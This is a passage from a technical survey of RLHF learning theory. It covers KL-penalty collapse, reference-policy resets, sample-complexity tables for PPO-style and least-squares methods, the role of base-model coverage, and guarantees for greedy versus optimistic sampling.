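The fixed penalty fails because it must be weak, with 1/η of order ε, for the final policy to come within ε of the best reward. A penalty this weak pulls the policy back strongly only after the optimal response has become exponentially rare.

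Earlier work had shown that softmax policy gradient can take exponentially long in problems with many steps, but this result shows that it can also happen in problems with a single step. The result is still a worst case, and the count depends on the target ε. If c were 1, the count would be about 3,000 steps at ε = 1/64 and 8 × 10¹³ at ε = 1/1024. The theorem does not cover the running example's target of 0.1.

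### Resetting the reference

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to change the policy from which the penalty measures distance. Training runs in stages, and at the start of each stage the current policy πₜ becomes the new reference. The stage then maximises

J(π) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ πₜ)

The exact solution is the NPG update with the reward in place of the critic. In the small example with η = 1, the probability of the best response rises from 0.2 to 0.245. It cannot fall, because no other response has a higher reward.

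After t exact stages the policy is proportional to π_base · exp(tη r), so it maximises J(π) − (1/(ηt))·KL(π ‖ π_base). Compare it with a policy u that samples from the base model and keeps only optimal responses. This policy earns the best possible reward J*, and its divergence from the base model is the average of log(1/π_base(optimal responses | x)). Since πₜ does at least as well on the penalised objective,

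J* − J(πₜ) ≤ KL(u ‖ π_base)/(ηt) ≤ log C_base/(ηt)

The earlier mirror-descent bound had log A here because the actor started from the uniform policy. For responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, log A is about 1,080, while log 6 is about 1.8.

Resets therefore allow a strong penalty in each stage without limiting how far the policy can eventually move. In practice, training solves each stage only approximately. Suppose that after each of T stages the policy is within a KL divergence of

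1/(64 C_base T² log(eT))

of the exact solution. Huang and colleagues prove that the final shortfall is then at most log(2C_base)/(ηT). For most prompts, every policy along the way also finds an optimal response at least half as often as the base model did. With C_base = 6, η = 1 and ε = 0.1, this takes 25 stages with a tolerance of about one in a million, and "most prompts" means at least 76% of them.

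For softmax-linear policies with a linear reward, they also count the gradient steps and samples needed to meet the tolerance. The table assumes features of length at most 1 and omits logarithmic and constant factors. Its example uses C_base = 6, W = 1, d = 10 and ε = 0.1.

| Algorithm | Gradient steps | Samples | Example: steps | Example: samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-NoClip | C_base W³/ε³ | C_base W³d/ε³ | 6,000 | 60,000 |
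| Rebel-OnPolicy | C_base W³/ε³ | C_base W³/ε³ | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| KimiPO | C_base^(5/4) W^(7/2)/ε^(7/2) | C_base^(5/4) W^(7/2)d/ε^(7/2) | 30,000 | 300,000 |

PPO-NoClip is a simplified PPO without clipping. It takes gradient steps on the penalised reward and uses importance weights to reuse one batch throughout each stage. The 1/ε³ factor comes from about 1/ε stages with about 1/ε² steps each. The strong penalty keeps the importance weights below a constant and makes the objective well behaved near the reference policy.

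The other two algorithms fit (1/η)·log(π/πₜ) to the observed rewards by least squares, up to an unknown constant for each prompt. Rebel-OnPolicy removes the constant by subtracting one response's equation from another's. KimiPO, modelled on the method behind the Kimi language models, replaces it with the average reward. This introduces a bias, so KimiPO needs a stronger penalty and therefore more stages, which increases its sample complexity by a factor of 1/√ε.

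Best-of-N generates 60 responses for every prompt and needs a reward signal each time someone uses the model, whereas the trained policy answers with one response. By these rough counts, PPO-NoClip uses fewer samples overall after about 1,000 prompts, even including the 60,000 it needs for training.

The theory also suggests hundreds of gradient steps per stage, while Huang and colleagues note that practitioners commonly take one to four. The analysis treats the whole response as one unit and assumes the learner observes its reward directly, so the counts do not apply to human comparisons.

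Huang and colleagues add that online DPO with a fixed reference is prone to the same collapse, because its objective has the same solution as the penalised reward. But their theorem is about gradient ascent on the reward. For softmax-linear policies, the squared-loss version of online DPO has a convex loss once the responses are fixed, so the theorem does not show that this version collapses.

### Coverage as a limit on computation

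XPO's bound shows that optimism can make up for poor coverage when feedback is the scarce resource. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) examines whether optimism can also save computation. The paper counts rewards and sampled responses separately, since a learner can generate many responses and request rewards for only a few.

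Their coverage coefficient C* is the largest factor by which the optimal penalised policy multiplies the base model's probability of any response. It is at most e^η. For each prompt x, the factor is also at most 1/π_base(optimal responses | x), because the normalising constant Z(x) includes the contribution of the optimal responses.

They prove that any algorithm must either ask for rewards on at least an eighth of all possible responses, or sample at least about

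min{exp(d/(2η²)), exp(η/2), C*}

responses in the worst case. The hard problem hides a single good response that the base model rarely writes. The learner can search over reward directions, which takes exponentially long in many dimensions, or keep sampling until the response turns up. With ten features, the bound never exceeds about 3. With a million features and η = 100 it is 5 × 10²¹, unless C* is smaller.

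SpannerSampling keeps the number of rewards small, and only the amount of sampling grows with C*. It first draws many pairs of responses from the base model, then collects rewards only for pairs whose difference in features points in a poorly explored direction. It measures how well a direction has been explored with the same matrix as the elliptical bonus, so only a limited number of pairs can qualify.

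In the second phase it repeatedly fits a linear reward, ignores the fitted reward wherever the first phase left too much uncertainty, and samples from the resulting policy. To do this, it draws responses from the base model and accepts each with a probability that increases with its estimated reward. Up to logarithms, the counts are

rewards: d²η/min{ε, 1/η}

sampled responses: C*η² × (number of rewards)²

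For d = 10, η = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is 10,000 rewards and 10¹⁰·C* responses. Generating each response with the final policy also takes about C* base-model samples, much like Best-of-N.

XPO explores only with policies from its own class. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm of this kind can solve all softmax-linear problems with both a polynomial number of rewards and a polynomial running time, even if the running time may also grow polynomially with e^η. The proof assumes the randomised exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture in complexity theory. This doesn't contradict the results on reference resets, because the number of rewards those algorithms use grows with the base model's coverage.

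Coverage of whole responses can also be much worse than coverage of single tokens. If the optimal policy gives the right token twice the probability that the base model does at each of ten steps, the ratio of their probabilities is 2 per token but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for the whole response. Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm whose computation depends on the token-level ratio. It works backwards through the response and requires the optimal policy to be softmax-linear at every token. A multi-step critic is useful again in this setting.

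### Greedy sampling under a penalty

Other results need neither optimism nor an assumption that the base model is good. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, analyse a learner that simply fits a reward to all past comparisons and follows the policy that is optimal for it under the penalty. In each round, it compares one response from this policy with one from the base model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, its regret over T rounds is of order

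e^η · D · log(|ℛ|T/δ)

where ℛ is the set of candidate rewards and D measures how often a new comparison can still be surprising.

The penalty ensures that the base model's responses cover every policy that could be optimal. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, each such policy gives every response between e^(−η) and e^η times its base probability, so the coverage factor is at most e^η.

The regret grows only logarithmically because the penalised objective is smooth around its maximum, so a small error in the reward has a second-order effect. The shortfall in each round is at most about η times the mean squared error of the reward, which falls roughly as 1/t, and the sum of 1/t over T rounds is about log T. With a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons needed for a shortfall of ε is of order ηe^(2η)/ε, instead of the usual 1/ε² rate.

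The answer depends on the size of η, because the factor e^η is 2.7 for η = 1 but 22,000 for η = 10. In simulations by Wu and colleagues with six actions and η = 1, greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than optimistic methods.

These guarantees apply to the penalised value. The bound for a single fixed reference requires η of about (log C_base)/ε to guarantee a plain reward within ε of the best. The factor e^η then becomes C_base^(1/ε), which is 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, in the example. The fast rate is therefore of little use for plain reward unless the penalty is strong enough to limit the improvement.

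*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) shows how much of this dependence is necessary when the learner observes rewards for A separate options. The lower bound on regret is of order ηA·log(T/(η²A)) when η is at most √(T/A), and about √(AT) when η is larger. An optimistic algorithm, KL-UCB, matches both up to logarithmic factors. For A = 4, T = 10,000 and η = 10, the first formula gives about 130, while the e^η term alone in the greedy bound exceeds T, which makes that bound useless here.

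Greedy sampling may do much better than its bound. But the two-response example suggests that methods without optimism do have some exponential dependence, because neither the base model nor a policy close to it is likely to generate the rare response.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) obtains still faster rates by judging only the response that the fitted reward ranks highest. The total regret of greedy online learning then stays below a constant, and learning from a fixed dataset needs only about log(1/ε) comparisons. Both results mainly require that, under every candidate reward, the best response beats all others by at least a fixed margin. Choosing the wrong response then requires a clearly wrong reward function, and the chance of fitting one falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

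Coverage still matters because the constant depends on it. If two candidate rewards disagree only about a response that the base model writes once in a million samples, a million comparisons may not distinguish them. The margin assumption is also doubtful for language, where two responses can differ by only a comma. Kang defends it as a restriction to differences that users would notice.

### When each premise holds

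These results differ in the base model and in how hard feedback is to get. Suppose first that the base model solves each problem one time in six and a program can check the answers. Feedback is then easy to get and optimal responses are common, so exploration bonuses add little. The main risk is that training destroys the coverage, and reference resets are the better-supported remedy.

Now suppose the base model solves each problem one time in a billion. The PPO-NoClip sample count becomes 10¹³, and Best-of-N needs 10¹⁰ responses per prompt. If the candidate policies have a simple enough structure, optimism can keep the number of human answers small, because evidence about common responses can help identify rare ones. But the lower bound on computation means finding those rare responses may still take an impractical amount of sampling.

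Between these cases, whether coverage is enough depends on how good the response must be. Even an excellent base model has almost no chance of writing the single best essay, so C_base is extremely large. Huang and colleagues extend their guarantee to any comparator policy, with a bound that depends on how well the base model covers that policy. A base model that often writes very good essays can therefore learn to write them reliably, though it is no longer guaranteed to write the best one.

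Whether optimism is needed also depends on the strength of the penalty. If the developer wants the model to stay close to the base model, with η around 1, greedy sampling is enough and the exponential factors are harmless. The case for optimism is strongest when the penalty is weak, the base model rarely writes good responses and each answer from a person is expensive. Foster and colleagues cite several studies in which existing models had good coverage for tasks of interest, and this favours the simpler methods on those tasks. These studies are no reason to expect good coverage on tasks that no current model can do.
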